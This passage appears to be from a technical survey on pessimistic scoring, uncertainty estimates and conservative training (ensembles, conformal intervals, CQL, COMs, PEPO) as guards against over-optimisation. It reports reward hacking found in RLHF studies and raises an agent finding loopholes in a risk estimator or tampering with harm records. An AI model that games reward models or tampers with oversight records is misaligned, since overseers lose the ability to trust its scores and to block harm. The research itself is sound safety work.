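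The proposal is also difficult in practice, because nobody can tell how large the safety margin should be without knowing where optimisation starts to do harm. A very low limit would be safe but would give up most of the benefit. Restricting the size of the model increases the approximation error.

Developers can sometimes find the turning point by experiment, because people can often judge a result even if they can't write a formula for what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it for language models, and Tian and colleagues found it for the wall task. These measurements weaken the claim that the turning point is unknowable, but they were possible only because the researchers could observe the true outcomes or a stand-in for them. A turning point found on one task also may not apply to another. Some of the planners Tian and colleagues tested never lost a solution, so stopping those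 early might only have produced worse plans.

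## Scoring actions by how uncertain the prediction is

Developers who can't make a model accurate everywhere can instead lower the scores of the predictions that are most likely to be badly wrong. The search then ranks actions by a *pessimistic score*:

pessimistic score = prediction − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty is an estimate of how far off this particular prediction may be, and λ sets its weight. If λ is zero, the search ranks actions by their predictions alone.

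In the traffic example, the best familiar plan has a predicted value of 4.3 and a typical error of 0.5. The best unusual plan has a predicted value of 10.8 and a typical error of 5. The familiar plan wins if

4.3 − 0.5λ > 10.8 − 5λ

which is true when λ is greater than about 1.4. Now suppose the program reports the error on unusual plans as 2 instead of 5. λ then has to exceed about 4.3. With λ = 2, the city would choose the familiar plan if the reported uncertainty were right. If it were too low in this way, the unusual plan would win by 6.8 to 3.3.

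λ also has to be larger when the search covers more plans. Among a million plans with the same 1% share of unusual ones, the best familiar plan would have a predicted value of about 5.4 and the best unusual one about 17.6. Even with correct error sizes, λ would have to exceed 2.7. But a large λ can also reject good plans. If the true values of unusual plans varied as much as the prediction errors do, the best-looking unusual plan would be worth twice as much as the best familiar one, but any λ above about 2.5 would reject it. Shrinkage settles such cases with a prior for each kind of plan. The pessimistic score doesn't need a prior, but somebody has to choose λ without one.

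### Estimating the uncertainty of one prediction

The most common estimate of uncertainty comes from an *ensemble*, a set of models that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. The models make roughly the same predictions where data are plentiful, because they are all trained to fit those data, but their predictions can differ where data are sparse. The standard deviation of the predictions therefore serves as the measure of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a two-armed slot machine with data on only one arm. The models' payout predictions differed about ten times as much for the arm without data as for the arm with data.

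Many ensembles have only about five members, so their variance estimates are rough. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that the relative error in a variance estimated from K members is about √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five.

A *Gaussian process* instead assumes that the values of any two actions are correlated by an amount that depends on how alike the actions are, so testing one action reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. If engineers know the exact value of one plan and its correlation with a new plan is c, the uncertainty about the new plan falls to √(1 − c²) of its previous level. That is 44% for c = 0.9 and 99.5% for c = 0.1.

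With the usual choices of correlation, this uncertainty grows with distance from the tested actions, so it depends on how engineers measure distance. If they compare road capacities, narrowing a bridge to one lane counts as similar to closing it, though only the closure cuts off ambulances. Once they have fixed the correlations, the uncertainty depends only on which plans they tested, so a run of surprising results wouldn't increase it.

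An approach that needs less computation checks whether an action looks unfamiliar. Developers train a small network on only typical examples to reproduce the main model's internal features. If the small network makes a large error in reproducing the features of a new action, the action is probably unlike those examples. This measures novelty rather than the main model's prediction error, and the main model can be right about a novel action or wrong about a familiar-looking one. A novelty check on predicted endings would have missed nearly all the failed plans in Tian and colleagues' wall task, because those endings looked familiar.

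#### Intervals that allow for the search

*Conformal prediction* builds an interval from the errors that a model made on actions with known outcomes. If 90% of those errors were smaller than 3, then the prediction plus or minus 3 should contain the true value about 90% of the time, as long as new actions come from the same source. A search breaks that condition. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, correct for this by giving each tested action x a weight:

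v(x) = (probability that the search proposes x) / (probability that the data collection produces x)

Errors on the kinds of action the search favours then count for more. When data are plentiful, developers can hold some back from training and use only those to build the interval. The new action gets a weight too, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The interval extends to the error size that has 90% of the total weight at or below it. When data are scarce, a more elaborate version also accounts for the search's dependence on the same data that the interval uses.

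Suppose the city's test records include m unusual plans, and the search proposes only unusual plans, each with equal probability. Familiar plans then have zero weight, and the new plan has 1/(m + 1) of the total weight. A 90% interval is finite only if m is at least 9, a 99% interval only if m is at least 99, and a 99.9% interval only if m is at least 999. If engineers have never tested an unusual plan, the method gives no guarantee.

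Fannjiang and colleagues tried the method on a fluorescent protein for which other researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 variants. They trained a model on between 96 and 384 variants, then drew new ones with a preference for high predicted brightness. The 90% intervals contained the measured value at most 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary. The intervals widened as the search favoured high predictions more strongly, and with little data and a strong search, many covered the entire range of possible values. In a second experiment, on the protein shell of a virus, more than 17% of the intervals were infinite at the strongest of seven search settings, compared with almost none at the four weakest. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the widths to decide how hard to search, and in the virus experiment they would have stopped at the fourth or fifth setting.

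The 90% is an average over repeated searches and doesn't apply to each action. If seriously harmful actions made up less than 10% of the proposals, the true value could lie outside the interval for every one of them. The guarantee also covers only a single draw from the search. If a program computes intervals for many candidates and picks the one whose interval has the best lower end, the weights don't account for that further selection. The weights also require known probabilities. Protein designers often have these, because they choose how to generate both the training variants and the new ones. The probabilities are unknown for a city's past traffic plans, because nobody has a formula for how engineers chose them.

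Even so, as Fannjiang and colleagues point out, neither a Gaussian process nor an ensemble comes with a practically useful guarantee about its uncertainty estimates, and a conformal method can use either as its starting point.

### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble measures disagreement, so it can't detect an error that all its members make. Suppose each member's error on unusual plans has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The typical disagreement between members is then

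σ × √(1 − ρ)

With σ = 5 and ρ = 0.84, this is 2, the misreported figure in the traffic example. Adding members doesn't help much, because the error of the average prediction can't fall below σ√ρ, which is 4.6. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for reward models. As an ensemble grows, optimising against its average leads to the policy that is best under the true reward if the models are unbiased, or under the biased reward if they share a bias.

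*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had shown how serious the problem was for language models. The Google researchers trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models by further training on labelled examples. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but two from different original copies scored different responses highest in a set of 16 more than half the time. This disagreement made ensembles more effective. In a summarisation task, searching with a single reward model produced summaries that beat the original system's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models from the same original copy raised this to 87.3%, and five from different copies raised it to 90%.

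Under reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent. An assistant came to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the training examples raters had preferred and about 8% of those they hadn't. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models gave higher scores for the same superficial feature. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

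Ensemble members are especially likely to miss the same harms, because models that learn from the same records have the same gaps. In at least 79% of the crash clips, neither of the driving models Vista and GEM generated a collision, so their disagreement about whether one would occur was zero. Adding the model trained with accident videos to the ensemble would have produced disagreement in most cases. This suggests that developers should vary the members' training data, not only their random seeds.

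### How a search finds underestimated uncertainty

The optimiser's curse applies to the uncertainty estimate as well as to the prediction. A search for the highest pessimistic score favours actions with overestimated benefits, underestimated harms and underestimated uncertainty.

Suppose the program reports the correct error of 5 for 90 of the 100 unusual traffic plans, but reports 0.5 for the other ten because they superficially resemble familiar plans. If the computer ignores uncertainty, one of these ten wins about 10% of the time, in line with their share of the unusual plans. If λ is large enough to rule out the other 90, one of the ten wins about two-thirds of the time, with an average true value of about −1.7. Raising λ further makes no difference, because the program subtracts the same small amount from these plans as from familiar ones. With a search ten times as large, one of the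 misjudged plans would almost certainly win.

The penalty still helps here, because without it the search would choose an unusual plan nearly every time. But testers would have to check both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates on the actions that the search selects. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists a version of this among its open problems: how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the program that estimates the risk of those actions.

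### The caution method

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests the novelty approach on best-of-N with a language model. In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" rewards an agent for visiting states where a small network's predictions are poor. The paper calls its method "caution" because it subtracts the same kind of prediction error instead of rewarding it.

The researchers trained a lightweight network to reproduce the features in one layer of a reward model. They trained it without labels, on the language model's own responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They measured the uncertainty for each new response as the squared difference between the reproduced and actual features. They then rescaled rewards and uncertainties to a standard deviation of 1 and chose the response with the highest reward minus λ times uncertainty.

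They drew up to 512 responses per question from a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard mostly tests other kinds of reasoning.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, 512 candidates | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus uncertainty, 512 candidates | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
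| Uncertainty alone, 512 candidates | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model alone, best number of candidates | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. Much of this gain came from avoiding the accuracy lost by searching too many candidates. With the best number of candidates, the reward model alone reached 79.3%, 1.8 points below caution's result at 512. Caution's main benefit is that developers don't have to find the best number. At 512 candidates, accuracy with caution was still 1.5 points below its peak.

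On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination scored only 11.0%, while dropping the reward model and choosing the response with the lowest uncertainty scored 22.1%. The combination also did worse than the reward model alone with a weaker search. At 512 candidates, the reward model favoured wrong answers so strongly that giving it any weight reduced accuracy, so the best λ was in effect infinite. A developer who had chosen λ on GSM8K, where the combination worked best, would have lost half the achievable accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

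Choosing the response with the lowest uncertainty means choosing the most typical one. This works when typical responses are good, but it misses unusually good ones. In the paper's example, a wrong answer with a high reward was long and ignored the instruction on how to format the final result, while the typical response was short, correct and properly formatted. The method may therefore be partly detecting formatting. The paper predicts that the method will carry over to safety tasks, but its experiments measured only whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful.

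Accuracy depended heavily on what the small network reproduced. When it had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. The method was less sensitive to λ. Accuracy on GSM8K was 80.2% with λ = 1.5 and 81.0% with λ = 4, but only 76.0% with λ = 0.67.

A more accurate small network made the method slightly worse. The two versions that reproduced the features best reached 78.4% and 80.2%, while four simpler versions with about twice the error reached 81.3% to 82.2%. If the network reproduces unfamiliar features as well as familiar ones, its error no longer distinguishes them. Developers who reduce that error, the usual measure of quality, could therefore make the network worse at detecting novelty.

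*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves, in a simplified setting, that the advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). The proof assumes that all the reward model's errors involve unfamiliar features, which excludes the errors that cause most trouble for this kind of penalty: shared or hidden errors on familiar-looking responses.

### Average, lower bound or worst case

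A search with several plausible models can score an action by their average prediction, by a lower bound that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from that average, or by the worst prediction from any of them. The made-up example below has five equally plausible models and λ = 2.

| Plan | Predictions of the five models | Average | Average minus 2 standard deviations | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
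| A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | **1.6** | 2 |
| B | 13, 12, −5, 12, 13 | **9** | −6.7 | −5 |
| C | 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 | 8 | −0.2 | **3** |

Plan B has the highest average, although one model predicts that it will do damage. C has the best worst case. A has the highest lower bound, but choosing it is hard to defend because all five models predict that C is better than A. The standard deviation counts unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones, so C loses points because it might be excellent.

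Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can replace the models' spread of predictions with a less favourable one, at a cost that rises with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If r is the predicted reward and β is the price of each unit of divergence, the worst that the opponent can do is

−β × log( average of e^(−r/β) )

With a very large β the opponent can afford no change, and the result is the plain average. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the worst prediction. If the predictions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is exactly

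μ − σ²/(2β)

This is a lower bound with λ = 1/(2β), except that it subtracts the variance instead of the standard deviation. With β = 1, the full formula scores the three plans above at 2.8 for A, −3.4 for B and 4.5 for C. Its score can never fall below the worst prediction, and it can never rank A above C.

Misreported uncertainty is more dangerous when the score subtracts the variance instead of the standard deviation. In the traffic example, the familiar plan wins if the weight on the variance exceeds 0.26. If the program reports the error on unusual plans as 2 instead of 5, the weight must exceed 1.7, which is more than six times as much. With the standard deviation, the same misreporting only triples the necessary weight.

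RLHF already has a coefficient β that sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β for the opponent, so that developers wouldn't have to tune λ separately. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal. Their proposal also removes a safety margin, because a developer who tunes λ by experiment may unknowingly correct for uncertainty estimates that are too small. The usual training for reward models makes uncertainty estimates less trustworthy, since it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

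In the 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the choice of rule made little difference. The plain average was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule did worse. The five ensemble members share most of their errors, so their disagreement is a poor guide to where the errors are. The worst-case rule also discards four of the five predictions.

#### Planning from recorded data

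The lower bound has been a standard tool in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. *MOPO* (2020) trains a model of the environment on the records and then trains a policy partly inside that model. At every simulated step, it subtracts λ times an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward. The estimate is the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble gives for its own prediction, so it includes some of the randomness in the outcome as well as the lack of knowledge. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, MOReL, which ends the simulation when the members of its ensemble disagree too much.

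If the uncertainty estimates are accurate and λ is well chosen, the policy should only improve on the recorded behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that in practice MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records contain it.

Ni and colleagues argue that the penalty itself is often the problem. In their slot-machine example, the known arm pays 0.5 on average and the records contain no data on the other. If λ is large enough, the agent always chooses the known arm, however good the other one is. They propose maximising the average result over all plausible models instead, with a policy that can react to what it observes. This agent tries the unknown arm a few times and then settles on the better one. Over 100 rounds, ten trials of an arm that pays nothing would lose 5 units, while a penalised agent that never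 tries an arm paying 0.9 would miss out on about 40.

Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, uses 100 models and no penalty. It set new records on 7 of 33 benchmark datasets and did relatively well where the recorded behaviour was poor. Its average score was below the best pessimistic method's in all four groups of tasks, narrowly in one (80.1 against 83.6) and widely in another (28.8 against 64.9). The researchers also tested NEUBAY with penalties of various sizes. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, excluding tasks on which the method scored zero.

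| Task group | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, varied records | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, narrow records | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered average scores, but the comparison favours λ = 0 because the researchers had tuned the other settings without a penalty. Results also varied widely between datasets. On one, from a simulated one-legged hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers chose settings for each dataset by measuring performance in the true environment, which nobody can do safely for an untested action that might cause serious harm.

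NEUBAY also ends a simulated sequence when the models' disagreement is higher than anywhere in the records, so it never plans from the most doubtful predictions. Ni and colleagues distinguish this from a penalty because it doesn't lower the value of unfamiliar actions.

The case for averaging is strongest when trials use few resources and their effects are reversible, as with the slot machine. An agent can't recover from a trial that does permanent damage. Averaging still counts such damage if any plausible model predicts it. If one of 20 equally plausible models predicts that closing a bridge will do 1,000 units of harm, this takes 50 units off the plan's average. The danger is harm that no plausible model predicts, which the lower bound and the worst case also leave out.

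### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the worst-case rule to harm alone. They compare the plausible models, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher than that estimate.

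Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the method takes plausibility into account. Let P(τ) be the probability of theory τ given the data, and let h(τ) be the probability of harm that it predicts for some action. The program finds the theory τ′ with the largest product P(τ) × h(τ). For the true theory τ*, this means that

P(τ*) × h(τ*) ≤ P(τ′) × h(τ′)

With enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so P(τ*) ≥ P(τ′) and therefore h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′). The cautious theory's estimate is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm, and a program can block any action for which this limit is too high. The proof doesn't establish how much data is needed.

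An agent's earlier choices determine what it observes, so its data aren't independent. To handle this, the program keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the highest estimate of harm among them. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then the probability that the true theory never leaves the set is at least 1 − δ.

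This condition can require a very small α. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high, so reward and safety conflict. The program began with 1,024 equally probable theories. Keeping the true one with 95% probability would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With a very small α, the program blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but got little reward. With a large α, the program usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler program that blocked actions by their average predicted harm, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more.

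Even a program that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action is exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%, so a harm limit has to account for how many actions the system will carry out.

Keeping several theories also helps when no amount of data can show which one the developers meant. A theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make identical predictions as long as the recording works, and an average might put most of its weight on the wrong one. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the plausible set with high probability until the recording first fails. If the theory about actual harm also classes tampering with the records as harmful, the program can block the first attempt.

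All these guarantees require the true theory to be among the candidates. If none of the theories could represent a person trapped under a car, the highest estimate of harm would still be too low. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute the bound for realistic systems and how to allow for errors in a neural network that approximates it.

### Caution about harm, or about benefit too

The agent in the exploding slot machine uses its average estimate of reward but a cautious estimate of harm. MOPO and the caution method penalise uncertainty about the whole score. A designer who wants to avoid serious harm has to choose between these approaches.

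The argument for penalising only uncertainty about harm is that mistakes about harm and mistakes about benefit have different consequences. In the antibiotic project, a molecule that failed to kill bacteria used up one laboratory test. Penalising molecules for uncertain benefits would have removed much of the unfamiliar chemistry the team had set out to explore. Uncertainty about whether a molecule is toxic to human cells is a better reason to hold it back.

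But a search also favours plans whose benefits are overestimated, and these errors can hide a net harm. Suppose that a plan has a well-measured harm of 3 and a predicted benefit of 10 with a typical error of 5. A penalty for uncertainty about harm alone hardly changes its score of 7. If the true benefits of such plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average true benefit behind a prediction of 10 is only about 0.4. The plan would then do about 2.6 units of net harm on average, even though its harm was predicted accurately.

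A penalty on harm alone also has to be larger to have the same effect on the ranking. In the traffic example, if errors in predicted benefit and predicted harm are independent and equally large, the familiar plan ranks first only when λ exceeds about 2.0, compared with 1.4 for a penalty on the total. The threshold is 1.6 if the harm errors are twice as large as the benefit errors, and 3.2 if they are half as large.

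A reasonable compromise is to shrink predicted benefits towards what similar actions have achieved, without a further penalty, and to use a cautious estimate for harms. This avoids rewarding imaginary benefits but still lets an action win if its benefit is very promising and well supported. It requires a sensible prior for the benefits, which may not exist for a new kind of action. In that case, it is safer to penalise uncertainty in both benefits and harms.

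When harms are summed over many people, the program should calculate the uncertainty of the total directly. In the earlier example of a million residents with slightly correlated errors, a program that assumed independent errors would report a hundredth of the true uncertainty. A program that added up the individual uncertainties would report ten times the true uncertainty and might block harmless plans. An ensemble can avoid both mistakes if each member predicts the total harm and the program measures the spread of those totals. The spread accounts for the correlation between residents' errors, but it misses errors that the ensemble's members share.

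## Training the predictor to mark down unfamiliar actions

A pessimistic score needs an uncertainty estimate for every prediction, and a search can exploit estimates that are too low. Developers can instead train the predictor to give low values to the unfamiliar actions that a search would otherwise choose. The search then ranks actions by the prediction alone.

### Conservative objective models

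Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed this approach for design problems such as robot shapes, DNA sequences and superconducting materials. The developer has a fixed set of past designs with measured values and can't test new ones along the way. An ordinary network trained on these records overrates some unfamiliar designs, and gradient ascent finds them. Training a conservative objective model (COM) means repeating three steps many times:

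1. Take some recorded designs and compare the model's predictions with the measured values.
2. From each of these designs, run 50 steps of gradient ascent against the model as it currently stands.
3. Adjust the model to fit the measured values better, to give lower values to the designs that the search reached, and to give higher values to the recorded designs.

The third step reduces this loss, where f(x) is the predicted value of design x, y is its measured value and α is the weight on caution:

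α × [ average f(x) over designs the search reached − average f(x) over recorded designs ] + ½ × average (f(x) − y)² over recorded designs

The squared error fits the model to the data. The first average lowers predictions for the designs the search reaches. On its own, it would also lower predictions for the recorded designs, because a network's predictions for similar designs tend to move together, so the second average raises those again. Nobody has to measure the designs the search reached, and the model lowers its predictions for them whether they are good or bad.

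The effect is easiest to see if the model can set each prediction separately. Let μ(x) be the share of searches that end at design x, and D(x) its share of the records. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f(x) = y − α × [ μ(x)/D(x) − 1 ]

The model underrates designs that appear more often in the search than in the records, and slightly overrates the others. The formula sets no lower limit on the rating of a design with no records, but in a real network, the design's similarity to recorded ones limits how far its rating falls.

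Suppose 1% of the plans in the city's records are unusual, and training can only raise or lower all the predictions for each kind of plan together. While every search ends on an unusual plan, the loss lowers the predictions for unusual plans by 99α and raises those for familiar plans by α. The best unusual plan starts 6.5 units ahead of the best familiar one, so any α above 0.065 reverses their order. But once every search ends on a familiar plan, the loss starts to raise the predictions for unusual plans again, because the records include them. Training balances when the best plans of the two kinds have equal predictions. About 7% of searches then end on unusual plans if α = 1, and 1.6% if α = 10. This share can't fall below 1%, so a very large α makes the search reproduce the mix of plans in the records.

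A good value of α depends on the scale of the measurements. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale the measurements and set a limit, τ, on how far the average prediction for the search's designs may exceed the average for recorded designs. The program adjusts α to enforce this limit. They used τ = 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and 2.0 for all those with discrete designs. To produce a final design, the program starts from the best recorded one and again takes 50 steps, which keeps the search in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

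They also prove that if α is large enough, the designs that the search reaches have an average predicted value no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes, among other things, a limit on how abruptly the true value can change between similar designs.

### Conservative Q-learning

COMs adapt an earlier method called conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed for learning a policy from fixed records. Its predictor estimates long-run value. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy afterwards. The records show only the immediate reward r and the next situation s′, so the training target uses the model's own estimate for the rest:

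target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the policy would take next, and γ is slightly below 1. If the records contain no example of a′, they cannot correct an overestimate of Q(s′, a′), and the error spreads to earlier situations. The policy then shifts towards actions with overestimated values, which makes the problem worse.

Like a COM, CQL adds one term that lowers Q for actions that the current policy or a search for high values would favour, and another that raises Q for recorded actions. If the weight α on these terms is large enough, and under simplifying assumptions, the policy's predicted value is no higher than its true value, though predictions for individual actions can still be too high. Without the term that raises Q, the predictions would be lower bounds for every action, but much looser ones.

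Kumar and colleagues checked this on a simulated hopping robot by subtracting the policy's true value from its predicted value:

| Behaviour in the records | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Mediocre and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |

Taking the lowest of 20 estimates did not stop the values from exploding, while CQL's errors were small and on the safe side.

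### Results then and now

CQL was a large advance in 2020. On records that mixed random and expert behaviour by the hopping robot, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert, and the best earlier method scored 11.1. On four harder maze tasks it scored between 15 and 61, while no earlier method exceeded 8.

In 2021, COMs came within one standard deviation of the best result on four of seven design tasks, with an average score of 0.985 against 0.852 for the runner-up. But each method could submit 128 designs and only its best one counted, so a method could score well even if the other 127 were poor. When methods were scored by their median design, COMs led by only 0.590 to 0.574.

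Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five tasks from the same benchmark, again scoring each method by the best of its 128 designs. COMs came eighth by average rank. Their own method, UGTL, came first. It links recorded designs into paths of gradual improvement and trains a generator to continue them.

| Task | Best recorded design | Gradient ascent on an ordinary model | COM | UGTL |
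|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

For both robots, ordinary gradient ascent produced designs worse than the best one already on record, and conservative training prevented this. On the other three tasks, conservative training slightly worsened the results. COMs remain a common baseline, for instance in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026), but they no longer achieve the best results.

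Qian and colleagues also offer a reason for training a model on the search's own path. They recount a proof that for some convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can make its average error very small from a manageable number of examples, yet no algorithm can use such examples to get reliably closer than about 0.5 to the minimum. The examples leave the region around the minimum unclear. Accuracy along the path is enough, however. Suppose gradient descent takes T steps across a region of diameter D, the true slope is at most G, and the model's slope is wrong by at most ζ at each point the search visits. For a convex function, the average of the points visited then has a value within

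(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum, however wrong the model is elsewhere. A longer search shrinks the first term but not the second. A COM also concentrates on the search's path, but it only lowers the predictions there, without learning the true values.

CQL has fallen further behind. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on 12 sets of records, and CQL's average score works out at 62. EDAC, which takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble and adds a training term to keep the members different, averaged 76. So the failure of plain ensembles in 2020 didn't rule out better ones.

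The strongest recent results come from ReBRAC-v2 (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), which has no penalty in its value training and instead trains the policy to stay close to recorded actions. It averaged 90.2 on six maze datasets and 33.6 on eight robot-hand datasets. CQL's original averages on tasks of the same names were 50.6 and 11.7, though differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. ReBRAC-v2 keeps some pessimism by using the lowest of four value estimates when choosing an action.

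One weakness of CQL is visible in the formula for f(x). If an action makes up 1% of the records and the policy always takes it, training lowers its value by 99α, even if that 1% amounts to thousands of well-measured cases. This may be why *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse on two tasks as the share of random behaviour in the records grew. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the penalty but restrict it to rarely recorded actions. They estimate how densely the records cover each action and multiply the penalty by

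max(0, 1 − density/ε)

which is zero for any action with a density of at least ε. Their argument for keeping a penalty is that when good actions are rare in the records, a policy that must stay close to those records mostly copies mediocre ones. An accurate penalty on unfamiliar actions lets developers loosen that constraint. This depends on a good density estimate, so the method brings back something close to the separate uncertainty estimate that CQL had avoided.

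### Pessimistic preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which a judge preferred, without first training a reward model. It treats the change in a response's probability as an implied reward:

implied reward = β × log( probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy ) + a constant for each prompt

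Training raises the implied reward of preferred responses above that of rejected ones. As with other searches, response quality can rise and then fall as training continues.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, present PEPO, a pessimistic version of DPO. It splits the preference data into parts and trains one model on each, using a slightly more cautious form of the DPO loss. After a correction that makes the models comparable, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. If three models give a response probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, it counts as 1% before rescaling. A program can sample from the result by drawing a response from one model and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability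 any model gives it, divided by the drawing model's own. Sampling takes longer when the models disagree.

The guarantee compares PEPO with any other policy π* that a developer might have wanted. The comparison counts true reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With high probability, PEPO falls short of π* by at most an amount that grows with √(C*/N), where N is the number of preference pairs and, for a single prompt,

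C* = Σ (probability of the response under π*)² / (its probability in the data)

If π* always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data, C* is 100. If that response never occurs in the data, C* is infinite and there is no guarantee. So PEPO is guaranteed to perform comparably to any policy whose usual responses are well represented in the data. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO uses the largest such figure over all policies, so poor coverage of a response π* would never give can still weaken the bound. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees, but they required knowledge of the process that generated the responses, which developers often lack, for example when the responses come from another company's models.

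The proof assumes that judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in true reward. It also assumes that the prompts and responses form a finite list and that the method learns nothing about one from another. The amount of data needed grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses, so the bound gives no usable figure for a real language model. The theory also requires 43 models for one prompt with 100 possible responses and 95% confidence, whereas two or three were enough in the experiments.

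Those experiments are still encouraging. On AlpacaEval2, a benchmark that compares pairs of responses, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few rounds of training and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stayed high. PEPO's best win rates were 76.1% with a Llama starting model and 87.2% with a Mistral one, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Adding more models eventually made the results worse because each model had less data to train on. The experiments used a quicker approximation that combines the models one token at a time, and they measured preferences rather than harm. If the judges in every part of the data overlook the same problem, all the models will learn to overlook it.

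### Searches that the training did not include

A COM corrects its predictions only at the designs that its own training search reaches. A method that recombines parts of designs, or samples millions of them, could reach designs whose predictions were never lowered in training. The proof covers at most 50 steps of gradient ascent from a recorded design.

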